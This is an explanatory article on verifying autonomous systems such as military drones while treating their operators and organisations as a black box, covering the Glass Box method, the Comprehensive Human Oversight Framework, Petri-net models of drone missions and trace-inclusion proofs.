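# Verifying an autonomous system's technical behaviour while treating its people and organisations as a black box

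## What does it mean to treat the people in an autonomous system as a black box?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that receives a goal from people and chooses its own actions to reach it, with limited human intervention. Examples include surveillance drones, robotaxis and AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Each works inside an organisation where operators configure it, supervisors approve its missions, and managers write the procedures that operators and supervisors should follow. Whoever checks such a system has to decide how much of that organisation to study. Treating the people as a black box means recording what they send to the system and what they do with its output, while leaving their reasoning, training and habits out of the analysis.

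The explicit proposal to treat people as a black box comes from research on military drones and autonomous weapons. *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) combines a checking method called the Glass Box with a grid of oversight called the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework. It treats the operators and their procedures as a black box while the drone is in the air.

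### Basic terms

There is no agreed definition of autonomy. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) lists three features that have some consensus: the system makes its own decisions to accomplish goals, humans intervene little, and the surroundings are complex and unpredictable. By that standard, even a sophisticated robot in an assembly plant is merely automated, because engineers control its surroundings tightly enough to predict every decision. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a doctrine publication since archived, similarly distinguishes automated systems, which follow predefined rules and so have predictable output, from autonomous systems, which work from a higher-level intent and whose individual actions may be unpredictable even when their overall activity is predictable.

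The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), which governs civil drones, defines an "autonomous operation" as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. A drone flying a fixed list of waypoints with its radio off would meet this definition but not the Ministry's.

Autonomy also comes in degrees. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) cites scales that run from 1, essentially human control, to 5, where the system makes all the decisions. The paper places most deployed systems towards the lower end, where operators keep much of the control and the legal responsibility. So the people a verifier leaves out can usually still change what the machine does.

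Leahy and colleagues informally define verification as the process of determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. The verifier is whoever does this, such as a manufacturer's test team, a certification body or an outside auditor. Some verifiers use logical proof, others run tests or simulations, and many prove things about a simplified model because the real system is too complex. A model leaves things out, so *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) advises checking results from models against the actual environment.

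Validation checks whether the requirements were the right ones. If a drone is required to stay below 120 metres, verification checks whether it does, and validation checks whether that limit protects the privacy of anyone underneath.

Accountability, by contrast, is a relation between people. Verdiesen and colleagues use the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A drone can therefore pass every test in an organisation where nobody is accountable, or break every rule on a flight for which a commander is fully accountable.

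A black box is a part whose inputs and outputs the verifier can observe but whose inner workings the verifier does not model. The interface is the set of commands, signals and actions that pass between the people and the machine. For a drone, it includes the map someone uploads, the launch command and the images the drone sends back. A trace is the sequence of events at the interface and in the world during one run. It can be a sequence that a log recorded or one that is only possible.

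### A surveillance drone and its three layers

Verdiesen and colleagues work with an unarmed military drone that gathers intelligence over a deployment area. The drone has to stay inside its Area of Operations, keep out of restricted zones and avoid places where an enemy might jam it. Before the flight, staff check the map, the weather and the limits on the route, and someone approves the mission. The operator has no contact with the drone in flight, because communications may fail. After landing, staff compare its flight path with those limits and record any violation in a debrief report.

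Suppose that this drone also has a geofence, and that an analyst must review its images before anyone uses them. In the 2020 draft of a European drone standard, part of the *Aerospace series*, "geo-awareness" means that the equipment detects an imminent breach of an airspace limit and alerts the remote pilot. "Geofencing" adds an automatic manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft out without any action by the pilot. The example needs geofencing because an alert would reach nobody on a flight without contact.

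In one possible trace, a planner loads the boundary at 09:40, an officer authorises the flight at 09:55, and the drone takes off at 10:00. It reaches the edge of its area at 10:31, turns back, and lands at 11:10. The analyst signs off the images at 15:00.

This arrangement has three layers. The technical layer is the machine's hardware, software and actions. The socio-technical layer is the operators, supervisors, procedures and organisations that configure, direct and use the machine. The governance layer is the institutions that set rules for those people, supervise them and hold them to account. Each of the drone's three controls has a part in every layer.

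| Control | Technical layer | Socio-technical layer | Governance layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence | Software that compares position with a stored boundary and turns the drone back | The planner who draws and loads the boundary | The authority that designates restricted zones |
| Take-off authorisation | A lock that keeps the motors off until an authorisation arrives | The officer who reads the plan and grants or refuses | The rules on who may authorise, and on what grounds |
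| Data review | The flight log and the recorded images | The analyst who examines them and signs off | The forum that receives the report and can demand an explanation |

A verifier who treats the people as a black box can examine everything in the technical column. From the middle column, the verifier sees only trace events marking the arrival of a boundary, an authorisation and a sign-off. The 15:00 entry does not record whether the analyst looked at the images.

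The take-off authorisation is an officer's approval of a single mission. It differs from the "operational authorisation" in civil law, which a national authority issues for riskier categories of flight and which can cover many flights.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the people around an AI system more finely than the three layers do, into staff, management, organisations, regulators or associations, and government. It follows a scheme that Jens Rasmussen devised in 1997 for analysing accidents. The first three groups would fall in the socio-technical layer and the other two in the governance layer. The three layers are detailed enough for deciding what goes into the black box.

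### Where the system ends

Official definitions of an unmanned aircraft system differ on whether it includes people. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *What is an unmanned aircraft system (UAS)?* includes the aircraft and the equipment needed to operate it safely. The European Commission likewise includes the aircraft and its control and monitoring unit, and treats the operator as a separate person or company. Military bodies tend to include the crew. The UK Ministry of Defence and NATO include the personnel needed to control the aircraft, and the U.S. Marine Corps also counts personnel. The FAA and the Marine Corps, both part of the US government, therefore define the system differently, although the hardware is possibly the same.

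Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009), in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, treat this as a practical problem for safety engineers, who cannot analyse a system until they have decided what belongs to it and what belongs to its environment. That decision changes what a verified claim covers. Suppose the planner mistypes a coordinate, and the stored boundary lies two kilometres too far east, across a restricted zone. If the system is the aircraft and its control unit, a verifier can truthfully report that the drone never crosses its stored boundary. If the system includes the planner, the natural claim is that the drone never enters the restricted zone, and that claim is false. The software is the same in both cases and works correctly. The 2020 draft of the geofencing standard deals with this gap by assuming that operators use up-to-date zone data before each flight.

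Alexander and colleagues propose a compromise called the Combined Autonomous System, which consists of the machine, its control interface and one responsible operator. The engineer analyses this unit over a set of expected scenarios. From outside, it is indistinguishable from a crewed aircraft, so the top-level requirements for crewed aircraft also apply to it. They call the approach only "basically adequate" and warn that it leads towards a single operator and a single place to assign blame. The drone example shows a further difficulty, because it involves a planner, an officer and an analyst. Whichever one is the responsible operator, the other two become part of the environment.

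They prefer a whole-system model, which treats both people and machines as components with responsibilities, capabilities and constraints, but they concede that few engineers have the skills for it. They also give a reason to begin with a smaller system. A safety analysis should first leave out anything present purely for safety, including an operator whose only job is to step in when something goes wrong. Otherwise, analysts can dismiss every hazard by saying that the operator will prevent it. Leaving people out can therefore make the analysis more rigorous, because it does not rely on interventions that may never happen.

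A narrow boundary has drawbacks too. Humans also maintain autonomous systems, interpret them for other people and retrieve them when they break down, and Alexander and colleagues hold that ignoring any of these roles leaves some risk unaddressed. They cite a British Army officer who died in Afghanistan while trying to recover a downed drone. In a less serious case, more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in the middle of a San Francisco street in June 2022 and blocked traffic for a couple of hours, until employees came and moved them. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, use the incident to argue that stopping is not always the safest way to fail. A requirement that covers only the car, such as that it stop when in difficulty, would not limit how long the street stayed blocked, because that depended on how soon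 a person arrived.

### Opaque machines and unmodelled people

"Black box" more often refers to the machine than to its operators. A verifier may be unable to inspect the software, or may be able to read it but not understand a neural network inside it. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) uses the opposite term, "white-box verification", for analysis of whether a system can end up in an unsafe state, which requires knowledge of the system's dynamics.

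An organisation is a black box in a different sense when the verifier has no model of how its members decide. The technology can be a black box when the organisation is not, and vice versa. A manufacturer's engineers may have all of a drone's source code but know nothing about the units that will fly it. *Navigating the black box*, a review of rules for AI-enabled drones, takes the reverse approach. It leaves aside how the AI reaches its decisions and concentrates on how people structure missions, on the ground that drones with identical hardware and AI raise different ethical and legal questions in different deployments.

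Verdiesen and colleagues use "black box" in both senses in one paper, which can cause confusion. They first apply it to the drone and give three reasons: manufacturers keep their software proprietary, the users who must follow the checks may lack technical training, and a method that ignores the internals works with any AI technique. Later they apply it to the socio-technical block during deployment without a separate defence. The reasons given for the drone do not automatically apply there, since proprietary code, for example, is no reason to avoid interviewing a planner.

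Treating the people as a black box means leaving the organisation unmodelled, whether or not the machine can be inspected. Rules can still apply to the people. Verdiesen and colleagues explicitly allow norms to apply to operators, who must, for instance, obtain approval before a flight. A verifier can see that an approval is missing without having to explain why the officer failed to give it.

### Why a verifier might leave the people out

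Verifiers often treat people as a black box without deciding to. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes human characteristics as "typically assumed and unassessed", which suggests a habit more than a policy. A verifier who chooses this approach can give several reasons, some better than others.

The most obvious reason to treat people as a black box is that the verifier may lack access to them. A manufacturer that certifies a drone before selling it cannot observe its future customers, and an outside auditor may receive only logs. Access depends on the verifier's position, however. Under the European rules, an operator applying for an operational authorisation must describe the roles, training and recent experience of its personnel, and its risk assessment must consider human error. An authority that receives this information can see much that a manufacturer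 cannot.

The lack of a valid model of human behaviour is a stronger reason. Thieme and colleagues observe that one might describe the average behaviour of highly trained staff who follow procedures in a nuclear power plant, whereas car drivers differ by age, experience and country. Even nuclear staff are harder to model than this suggests. Alexander and colleagues reject the picture of operators as procedure-following machines, because following a real procedure takes interpretation and judgement, and people under pressure step outside their defined roles. They add that plant operators struggle to stay vigilant through long quiet periods and then have to intervene suddenly. A verifier may reasonably prefer having no model of the operator to having a wrong one, since a proof that depends on an alert and obedient operator is of little use when the operator has dozed off.

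Treating people as a black box also saves effort. According to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), models of the human are typically not readily available and take substantial effort to develop. A model of one drone unit might then need rebuilding when the unit's staff or procedures change, even if the geofence software stays the same. One method that fits many organisations is therefore attractive, and a requirement on the flight path can apply unchanged to an army, a police force and a delivery company.

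Secrecy deserves the most suspicion as a reason for treating people as a black box. A defence ministry may have good grounds for withholding its rules of engagement or the names of its planners. But its own conduct is in question, and an outsider cannot easily tell a security need from a wish to avoid scrutiny.

Whatever the reason, the verifier can examine only the machine, the interface and the trace. What can still be verified from these, and what is lost when the planner's typing error or the analyst's unread images are hidden inside the box?

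## Where does the idea come from, and how is it carried out?

The proposal comes from a 2021 paper on drones, in which Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues combined two earlier pieces of work. Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, including Virginia Dignum, designed the Glass Box method to check AI software using only its inputs and outputs. Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Dignum designed the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework to show where people lose control over autonomous weapons.

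### The Glass Box method

Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Governance by Glass-Box*, give three reasons why outsiders may be unable to see how an AI system reaches its decisions. The algorithm may have no simple explanation, the owner may want to save money or protect trade secrets, and the input data may be private. They point out that people and companies also make opaque decisions, which audits, contracts and monitoring keep in check. The Glass Box method applies the same kind of check to software. Because it borrows from how auditors already deal with organisations, extending it from software to the staff around a drone was a fairly small step.

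The work starts with an interpretation stage, in which stakeholders turn abstract values into requirements that a verifier can test. A value such as privacy is too vague to test directly, so stakeholders first agree on a norm, a rule about what must, may or must not be done. They write the link between norm and value in the form "X counts as Y in context C". For a surveillance drone, switching the camera off above houses might count as respecting privacy on a training flight, but not on a flight where the drone also records phone signals. Because the statement includes the context, stakeholders have to reconsider it whenever the context changes.

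Next they turn the norm into a requirement on the system's inputs or outputs, and record that this requirement exists "for the sake of" the norm. The drone's requirement might be that its log contains no image taken within 50 metres of a house. Readers can use "counts as" to see what satisfies a value and "for the sake of" to see why a requirement is there. An engineer who later wants to drop the 50-metre limit can look up which norm and value depend on it.

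In the observation stage, the verifier tests each requirement. Aler Tubella and colleagues allow formal verification (mathematical proof), simulation or monitoring of the running system. A test can be a yes-or-no check of whether someone took an action, or it can require statistics on thousands of cases.

Some norms are easy to build into a system but hard to check. A bank could train a neural network on its past decisions so that the network treats new applicants like earlier ones. Checking that no decision ever strays more than a set percentage from similar cases is much harder. Aler Tubella and colleagues therefore require that a machine can verify any norm used at the observation stage with the time and resources available, and that the check takes little enough time and computation to run at any moment.

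### Fairness in a mortgage decision

The 2019 paper uses the example of software that decides on mortgage applications, with fairness as the value. A decision can be fair between the bank and the customer, between one customer and another, and over time, meaning that the bank does not change its policy overnight without warning. Each perspective leads to different norms.

The paper offers two possible norms for fairness between bank and customer. Let *p* be the monthly payment, *I* the customer's expected monthly income, *L* the loan, and *V* the execution value of the property (what it would fetch in a forced sale).

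- If *p* < 0.30 × *I*, the bank should grant the loan, because the customer can afford it.
- If *L* < 0.70 × *V*, the bank should grant the loan, because it could sell the property and recover its money after costs.

Suppose a customer expects to earn $4,000 a month and would pay $1,100 a month on a loan of $190,000 for a house with an execution value of $200,000. The payments come to 27.5% of income, so the income norm requires the bank to lend. The loan is 95% of the execution value, so the property norm does not. If satisfying either norm is enough, the bank has to lend, even though a forced sale might not cover the debt. If the customer has to satisfy both, the bank may refuse. The method has stakeholders combine such norms with a logical "and" or "or", so somebody has to decide explicitly whether one is enough.

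The two norms limit the software without determining every decision, and neither requires the bank to refuse anyone. The software may still lend to a very high earner whose payments exceed 30% of income, because plenty of money would be left over.

To treat customers fairly, the paper suggests that two people should get the same decision if they are in the same five-year age bracket, their monthly incomes differ by no more than $100, and their loans differ by no more than $5,000. This similarity norm can clash with the income norm. For example, two applicants of the same age might want the same loan, with payments of $1,200 a month. One earns $4,010 a month, and 30% of that is $1,203, so the income norm requires the bank to lend. The other earns $3,990, and 30% of that is $1,197, so the income norm allows the bank to refuse. But the similarity norm requires the bank to lend to both, because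 their incomes are only $20 apart. A third applicant who earns $3,900 is similar to the second and must get the loan as well. With enough applicants, strict enforcement would extend the duty to lend to lower and lower incomes, in steps of up to $100.

Aler Tubella and colleagues do not defend these particular thresholds. They want the choice of norm to be visible, because bias can enter through the definition of "similar". For example, a bank that compares expected income over ten years instead of one favours people with permanent jobs over those on temporary contracts.

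Values can also conflict. A couple may qualify for a loan today while expecting a child and planning to work part-time, which would cut their income by a quarter. Fairness to the bank might require them to disclose this, but they might be entitled to keep it private. The paper suggests a compromise in which customers give the bank the same information they already give the tax agency and nothing more. A verifier can easily check the corresponding requirement by looking at which data fields staff enter into the software.

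Some of these norms take far more work to check than others. A verifier can check the income norm from one customer's file, but checking the similarity norm requires comparing applicants with each other, and 1,000 applications make 499,500 pairs. The limits also have to work when circumstances change. A rule that caps the mortgage rate at 1.5 times the central bank's rate allows 6% when the central bank's rate is 4%, but allows no interest at all when that rate falls to zero. A cap of two percentage points above the central bank's rate avoids that problem, though according to the paper it may be too loose to guarantee much fairness.

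### The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework

*Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen's 2024 doctoral thesis, gives the fullest account of the framework. It begins with the debate on autonomous weapons, where many people demand "meaningful human control". Verdiesen objects that different disciplines understand control differently. Engineers and soldiers usually mean the ability to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which nobody has over a fully autonomous weapon after launch. The thesis therefore concentrates on oversight, which includes the institutions that supervise and judge people. Oversight can work before and after a launch, even if nobody can intervene in between.

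The framework is a three-by-three grid. The rows are the technical, socio-technical and governance layers, which Verdiesen adapted from an earlier model of cyberspace. The columns are the phases before, during and after deployment. Each of the nine blocks should contain some means of control. Verdiesen tried out the grid on conventional weapons by filling it with the instruments the Dutch armed forces use.

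| | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance layer | Supervision in advance: a UN or NATO mission mandate | The military's own targeting process, with no independent monitor | Review: an evaluation that informs parliament |
| Socio-technical layer | Control in advance: rules of engagement | Ongoing control: a forward air controller, who directs the release of weapons | Account of conduct: an after action report |
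| Technical layer | Input: a setting that determines how tightly people control the weapon | Feedback: the guidance loop in some missiles | Output: an assessment of the damage |

The blocks depend on each other. Staff need the damage assessment to write the after action report, and the later review should draw on those reports. A missing block in the middle column can therefore weaken the right-hand column. Verdiesen argues that if no independent institution monitors a deployment, the forum that later judges it cannot confirm that the conduct described to it took place.

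The grid shows two gaps during deployment. In the governance layer, Verdiesen's literature review found no process for an institution to oversee a system while it is in use. Military targeting fills this block only in part. It is a six-phase cycle for choosing targets, planning attacks and assessing the results, but nobody outside the military monitors it, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

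The gap in the socio-technical layer, by contrast, comes from autonomy. A forward air controller can exercise ongoing control over the release of an ordinary weapon. A fully autonomous weapon selects its own actions after launch, so by definition no operator controls them. Weapons with less autonomy may accept commands in flight, but Verdiesen doubts that operators can always supervise them effectively, given the weapons' speed and complexity.

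### Putting the method on the grid

Verdiesen and colleagues propose the Glass Box to close both gaps. They place the interpretation stage in the left-hand column, before deployment. Stakeholders start with values in the governance layer, derive norms for the people and procedures in the socio-technical layer, and turn those into requirements in the technical layer. For the surveillance drone, the value might be lawfulness, the norm that no flight may cross a restricted zone, and the requirement that the flight path stay outside a given set of coordinates.

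The paper places the observation stage in the middle column. An institution in the governance layer monitors the system's behaviour, and someone in the technical layer verifies it against the requirements. The socio-technical block between them is the black box. In the right-hand column, the paper adds a review stage that the original Glass Box did not have, where a forum can hold someone in the socio-technical layer to account for what happened in the technical layer. The findings should then inform the interpretation stage of the next deployment.

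The Glass Box addresses the governance gap better than the gap in ongoing control. A monitor gives an institution a task during deployment, where it previously had none. But it gives the operator no power over the machine's actions, and the socio-technical block remains a black box. The 2021 paper suggests that the method "could solve" both gaps. Verdiesen also uses the more cautious word "mitigate", which fits better because an operator may know about a violation without being able to stop it.

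### The drone as a Petri net

This difference is larger in the drone case. The operator has no contact with the drone in flight, so all checks take place before take-off or after landing. The grid puts observation in the "during" column, but here staff examine the flight only after it ends. Verdiesen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can notice a violation or intervene while the drone is in the air.

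The norms in this case are the three limits on the route, which concern the Area of Operations, the restricted zones and the threat of electronic warfare, such as jamming. They come from existing Dutch Ministry of Defence rules, so the researchers did not need to derive them from values. Staff translate each norm into coordinates for planning the route and checking it afterwards.

The researchers modelled the procedures with Coloured Petri Nets. A Petri net is a diagram of a process in which circles stand for states and boxes for events. Circles can hold tokens, and an event can happen only when every circle leading into it has one. The event then removes those tokens and places new ones in the circles that follow. In a "coloured" net, each token can also carry data, such as a mission number or a set of coordinates. For the drone, the rule is roughly that a positive observation adds a token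 and a negative one does not.

The pre-flight net begins with checks on the map and the weather. If there is no map, staff request one, and if the weather is bad, they replan the mission. They then check the three limits on the route. If the boundaries of the Area of Operations are unknown, for example, the process loops back until someone supplies them. After these checks, staff calculate a flight path and seek approval. If approval is refused, the process loops back until they have dealt with the reason. Once the пath is approved, they request a drone from a shared pool and fly the mission.

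The post-flight net has two branches that run at the same time. Staff check whether the drone respected the three limits in one branch and whether it followed its planned path in the other. All results go into a debrief report, including those that show no problem.

### A compliant flight and a violation

Two imaginary flights show how the nets work. In the first, taken from the earlier example, the drone turns back at the edge of its area. In the second, a gust carries the drone 150 metres into a restricted zone at 10:22, and the geofence brings it out a minute later.

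| Observation | First flight | Second flight |
|---|---|---|
| A map is available and the weather is suitable | Token | Token |
| Staff know all three limits on the route | Token | Token |
| An officer has approved the mission | Token | Token |
| The drone stayed within its Area of Operations | Token | Token |
| The drone avoided restricted zones | Token | No token |
| The drone avoided the electronic warfare threat | Token | Token |
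| The drone followed its planned path | Token | No token |

On the second flight, everything before take-off goes as it should. The officer learns about the violation only after the drone has landed and someone has compared its log with the map. The debrief report then records the crossing and the deviation from the path.

Running both post-flight checks helps staff find the cause. This drone crossed the zone and left its planned path, so they would look first at the weather, the navigation and the geofence. If it had crossed the zone while following its planned path, they would suspect the plan. The verifier can tell these cases apart without inspecting the drone's software or interviewing the planner.

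The result also depends on where the coordinates come from. In the earlier example, a planner's typing error put part of a restricted zone inside the stored boundary. A pre-flight check that the boundary is known would still pass, and so would a post-flight check if staff compared the flight log with the stored boundary. They would find the violation only by comparing the log with the zone as the responsible authority had drawn it. The post-flight check therefore needs coordinates from a source independent of the planner.

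After the observations are collected, the verifier can work back up from requirements to values. Suppose the stakeholders agreed that respecting all three limits and obtaining approval together count as a lawful flight on this mission. The first flight meets every condition, so the verifier can report that it was lawful in the agreed sense. The second flight does not, so the verifier cannot report that it was lawful. This does not show that it was unlawful, because a "counts as" statement gives conditions that are enough to satisfy a value, and there may be other ways to satisfy it. For instance, a drone that entered a restricted zone to avoid a collision might have a good legal excuse. Someone has to judge that at the review stage.

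Some requirements are harder to check than a flight path. Verdiesen and colleagues note that a slow manual check can delay operations even when it is the only reliable one. They suggest either relaxing such a check, for example by doing it at random intervals, or changing the requirement. A unit whose analyst cannot examine every image before the next mission might examine a sample instead, though it would miss some violations.

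### The review stage

The review stage uses Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. Verdiesen lists four kinds of forum that could hold people to account for autonomous weapons. Politicians can question a minister, a court can try a crime, an outside committee can audit the operation, and a supervisory body within the defence ministry can examine professional conduct. Verdiesen leaves out informal accountability to the public and campaign groups, because they have no formal process and cannot impose sanctions.

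The thesis also contains a slip in its choice of actor. The framework places the actor in the socio-technical layer, among the people, but when Verdiesen fits the surveillance flight to the grid, the drone appears as the actor in that block. This matters because a drone cannot justify its conduct or face consequences in the way Bovens requires. For the second flight above, the forum would have to question someone such as the planner, the authorising officer or the head of the unit. The nets show which step failed, but not which of these people should answer for it.

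An invented case in the thesis shows how a review might change a requirement. An armed autonomous system protects soldiers who are clearing explosives from a road. It detects three people behind a rock, identifies them by facial recognition as members of an opposing group with 99% confidence, and attacks. The later review finds that the system's confidence was 100% for two of them and only 97% for the third. The average is 99%, so the system met the requirement as its developers had implemented it. An auditing committee then discovers that the developers had applied the threshold to the group when it could have applied to each person.

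The review of the attack revealed the three confidence levels, but the auditors had to study the technical requirements to explain them. A review may therefore need to look further inside the system than routine monitoring does. The remedy is to return to the interpretation stage, where stakeholders can state that the threshold applies to each individual.

Organisations do not always feed such findings back. According to Verdiesen, Dutch reviews of past missions often do not influence new mandates, partly because the Netherlands conducts the reviews while the UN or NATO writes the mandates. The thesis proposes giving the task to the committees that some states use to check whether new weapons comply with international law. These checks, known as Article 36 reviews, differ from country to country, and most take place when a state develops or buys a weapon. Verdiesen recommends an international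 standard for them and more frequent reviews for autonomous weapons.

### Which part is the black box?

The 2021 paper uses "black box" both for the drone and for the socio-technical block during deployment. *Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework to Ensure Accountability over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2022), a short conference abstract, uses the term only for the socio-technical block.

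The 2024 thesis is unclear about what the black box is. One chapter describes the Glass Box as built around a black box, identified in brackets as the drone or weapon. The summary has almost the same sentence, but its brackets place the black box in the socio-technical layer during deployment. Verdiesen does not comment on the difference.

The two readings are compatible if they refer to different parts at different times. The drone's software is a black box in all three phases, but the people are one only in the middle phase, when the drone is in the air. Before the flight, a verifier can see whether staff checked the weather and obtained approval, and afterwards whether they evaluated the route and handled the images as the norms require. Verdiesen and colleagues insist on these checks, and they extended the Glass Box so that norms could apply to operators as well as to the machine.

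On a flight without contact, the verifier loses little by treating the middle block as a black box, because the operator can't send commands to change the drone's path. The verifier loses more once there is a radio link. If an operator orders the drone to leave its planned route at 10:20, the verifier can record the command but not the operator's reason for giving it. The 2021 paper allows for norms on in-flight behaviour where contact is possible, but it leaves the details to future work.

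Even before and after the flight, a verifier sees what the people do but not how they decide, so by the general definition they are a black box throughout. In the paper, the term covers only the phase in which the method collects no observations of the people at all.

### How far has anyone tested it?

Verdiesen and colleagues acknowledge that they have done little testing. They call the drone case a "toy example" and say that the nets leave out some steps of real mission planning. They do not know whether the approach would work for other military systems, for autonomous vehicles or in medicine.

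The nets draw on a US Army manual and on conversations with experts at the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Verdiesen describes two ways to evaluate them but carries out neither. One is to have software compute every state a net can reach, which could show, for example, whether any sequence of events leads to a flight without approval. The other is to ask specialists in military drones whether the nets resemble real procedures. A net could pass one of these checks and fail the other. Neither would show that a unit using the method becomes more accountable, which would require studying a unit that had adopted it.

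Verdiesen collected informal feedback on the oversight framework through presentations, group discussions and interviews. The interviewees included an academic, an applied researcher and two air force drone operators. In the thesis, Verdiesen gives lack of time as the reason for not validating the framework formally.

Verdiesen tested one part of the interpretation stage empirically by inviting 33 experts to discuss the values at stake in the road-clearing scenario. Fourteen took part, and 12 gave usable answers. They ranked several ways the weapon could respond, discussed values such as safety and accountability, and ranked the responses again. Both times they preferred a system that only warned the soldiers. After the discussion, two less popular options swapped places, with an automatic attack after facial recognition with 99% confidence moving ahead of one based on recognising weapons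 alone.

Verdiesen concludes that discussing values changed what the participants found acceptable. The evidence for this is weak because the change was small and most participants said they had not meant to change their rankings. Everyone also took part in a discussion, so the change could have come partly or wholly from ranking the options twice.

The discussion shows more about the difficulty of interpretation. A computer vision expert thought 99% confidence was too uncertain and did not improve the system, while military participants without that expertise took the same figure as a sign of greater reliability. They could all agree on safety as a value and still disagree about whether a 99% threshold achieves it.

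No case in the thesis covers the whole process from values to a debrief report. The expert discussion produced a list of important values, but Verdiesen did not turn them into observable norms. The observable norms in the drone case came instead from existing military rules, which suit the method unusually well because staff can compare a flight path with lines on a map. Verdiesen plans to extend the approach to privacy, for example when a drone gathers information near a village, and expects that such values can be turned into observable norms. The thesis leaves open how much of a value like privacy those norms could capture.

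## What can be proved if the people may do anything at all?

A verifier with no model of the people can still prove things about a machine by assuming nothing about what they will do. The verifier replaces the planner, the officer and the pilot with an unrestricted operator, which may send any command at any time, or none. If the machine meets a requirement in every run with this operator, it also meets the requirement with a trained crew, an exhausted crew or a thief.

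### The trace-inclusion argument

*M* is the machine, *H* is the real people who operate it, and *U* is the unrestricted operator. Traces(*M*, *H*) is the set of traces that can occur when *H* operates *M*.

1. Take any trace that can occur with the real people. At each point in it, they either sent a command or stayed silent. The unrestricted operator could have done the same, and the machine, which receives only the command, could have responded in the same way. The trace is therefore also possible with the unrestricted operator, so Traces(*M*, *H*) ⊆ Traces(*M*, *U*).
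2. Suppose the verifier has proved that every trace in Traces(*M*, *U*) has some property *P*. Every trace in Traces(*M*, *H*) belongs to that larger set, so it has *P* as well.

The verifier needs no information about *H* except that these people affect the machine only by sending it commands.

Kupferman and Vardi, in *Module Checking Revisited*, apply this reasoning to any "open system", one whose behaviour depends on how it interacts with its environment. Their counterpart of *U* is the "maximal environment", which leaves open every choice an environment could make. Their version covers "universal" requirements, which must hold in all of a system's possible behaviours. Adding behaviours can never make such a requirement easier to satisfy, so a system that meets it in the maximal environment also meets it in every other environment.

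The argument works in only one direction. If *P* fails with the unrestricted operator, it may still hold in practice, because the real people might never send the commands that cause the failure. A failed proof gives the verifier a specific bad trace to examine but no estimate of how likely that trace is.

### A drone with three zones

The surveillance drone in the earlier examples had no contact with its operator in flight. Suppose it now has a radio link to a pilot. The drone can be in one of three zones, which are the inside of the permitted area, its edge, and the outside. The pilot can send three commands. "Forward" moves the drone one zone outwards, "back" moves it one zone inwards, and "hold" keeps it where it is. The drone treats silence as "hold". It starts inside, and its geofence treats "forward" as "hold" when the drone is at the edge.

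| Current zone | After "forward" | After "back" | After "hold" or silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Edge | Inside | Inside |
| Edge | Edge (blocked) | Inside | Edge |

The drone must never be outside. This is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up in a finite trace. To prove it, the verifier checks the six results in the table. The drone starts inside, and no command takes it from the inside or the edge to the outside, so no sequence of commands can take it there. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of ten commands, and the six checks cover all of them, along with every longer flight.

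If the manufacturer removes the block, "forward" at the edge takes the drone outside. The proof then fails, and the shortest failing trace has two commands:

inside → "forward" → edge → "forward" → outside

With the block in place, the verifier does not need to know whether a real pilot would ever send the second "forward". That depends on training, procedures and attention, which the verifier has not modelled.

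Similarly, the unrestricted operator may send a take-off authorisation at any moment, even before anyone has planned a route, but the motor lock ensures that an authorisation precedes take-off in every trace. The verifier can therefore prove that the drone never takes off without one. The proof does not cover whether the officer read the plan first.

The unrestricted operator represents only people. The table above does not include wind, so the proof does not cover a gust like the one in the earlier example. To make the guarantee hold in wind, a verifier has to add gusts to the model. The engineers might then need to place the edge zone far enough from the boundary that no expected gust can carry the drone across.

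### Requirements that depend on a person

Some requirements consist of a human act. The requirement "An analyst reviews every flight" fails because the unrestricted operator may do nothing after the drone lands, and no change to the drone can make an analyst look at the images.

The verifier can sometimes replace such a requirement with one on the machine. For example, the ground station could withhold all images until a sign-off arrives, or the drone could stay grounded until its last flight is signed off. Both are safety properties that can hold whatever the operators do, and both ensure that a missing sign-off has consequences. They are weaker than the original requirement, since a flight might stay unreviewed forever and an analyst might sign off without looking.

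Progress can also depend on a person. The property "the drone eventually returns" fails if only the command "back" brings it home, because the unrestricted operator may send "hold" until the battery is empty. Engineers can solve this by making the return automatic. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe a drone that inspects underground mines without GPS, where the signal may fail. Its developers worked on a function that makes the drone retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as signal loss. Such a function can make the return provable without a cooperative operator, provided that the operator cannot keep cancelling it.

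Assuming that the operator may do anything can be unreasonably pessimistic, since most operators want their drone back. In *Pareto-Rational Verification*, Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines (2022) note that a faithful model of the environment may be difficult or impossible to build when software interacts with human users, such as the drivers around a self-driving car. They propose listing the environment's objectives instead and checking only the behaviours that are rational given those objectives. A behaviour is rational if no other available behaviour would achieve all the same objectives and at least one more.

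One example is a self-driving car that has to cross a junction without an accident. The environment consists of two other cars and the system that controls the traffic lights. The environment's objectives include turning each light green eventually and letting cars cross safely. An unrestricted environment could keep the car's light red forever, so the verifier could never prove that the car gets across. Limiting the environment to rational behaviour may make a proof possible, but the result no longer covers a driver who is drunk, distracted or pursuing an objective missing from the list.

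### Claims about what remains possible

The trace-inclusion argument does not apply to claims about possibility, such as a manufacturer's claim that the operator can always recall the drone. A single trace does not show what else could have happened at each point, so the verifier has to consider a tree in which every available choice starts a new branch.

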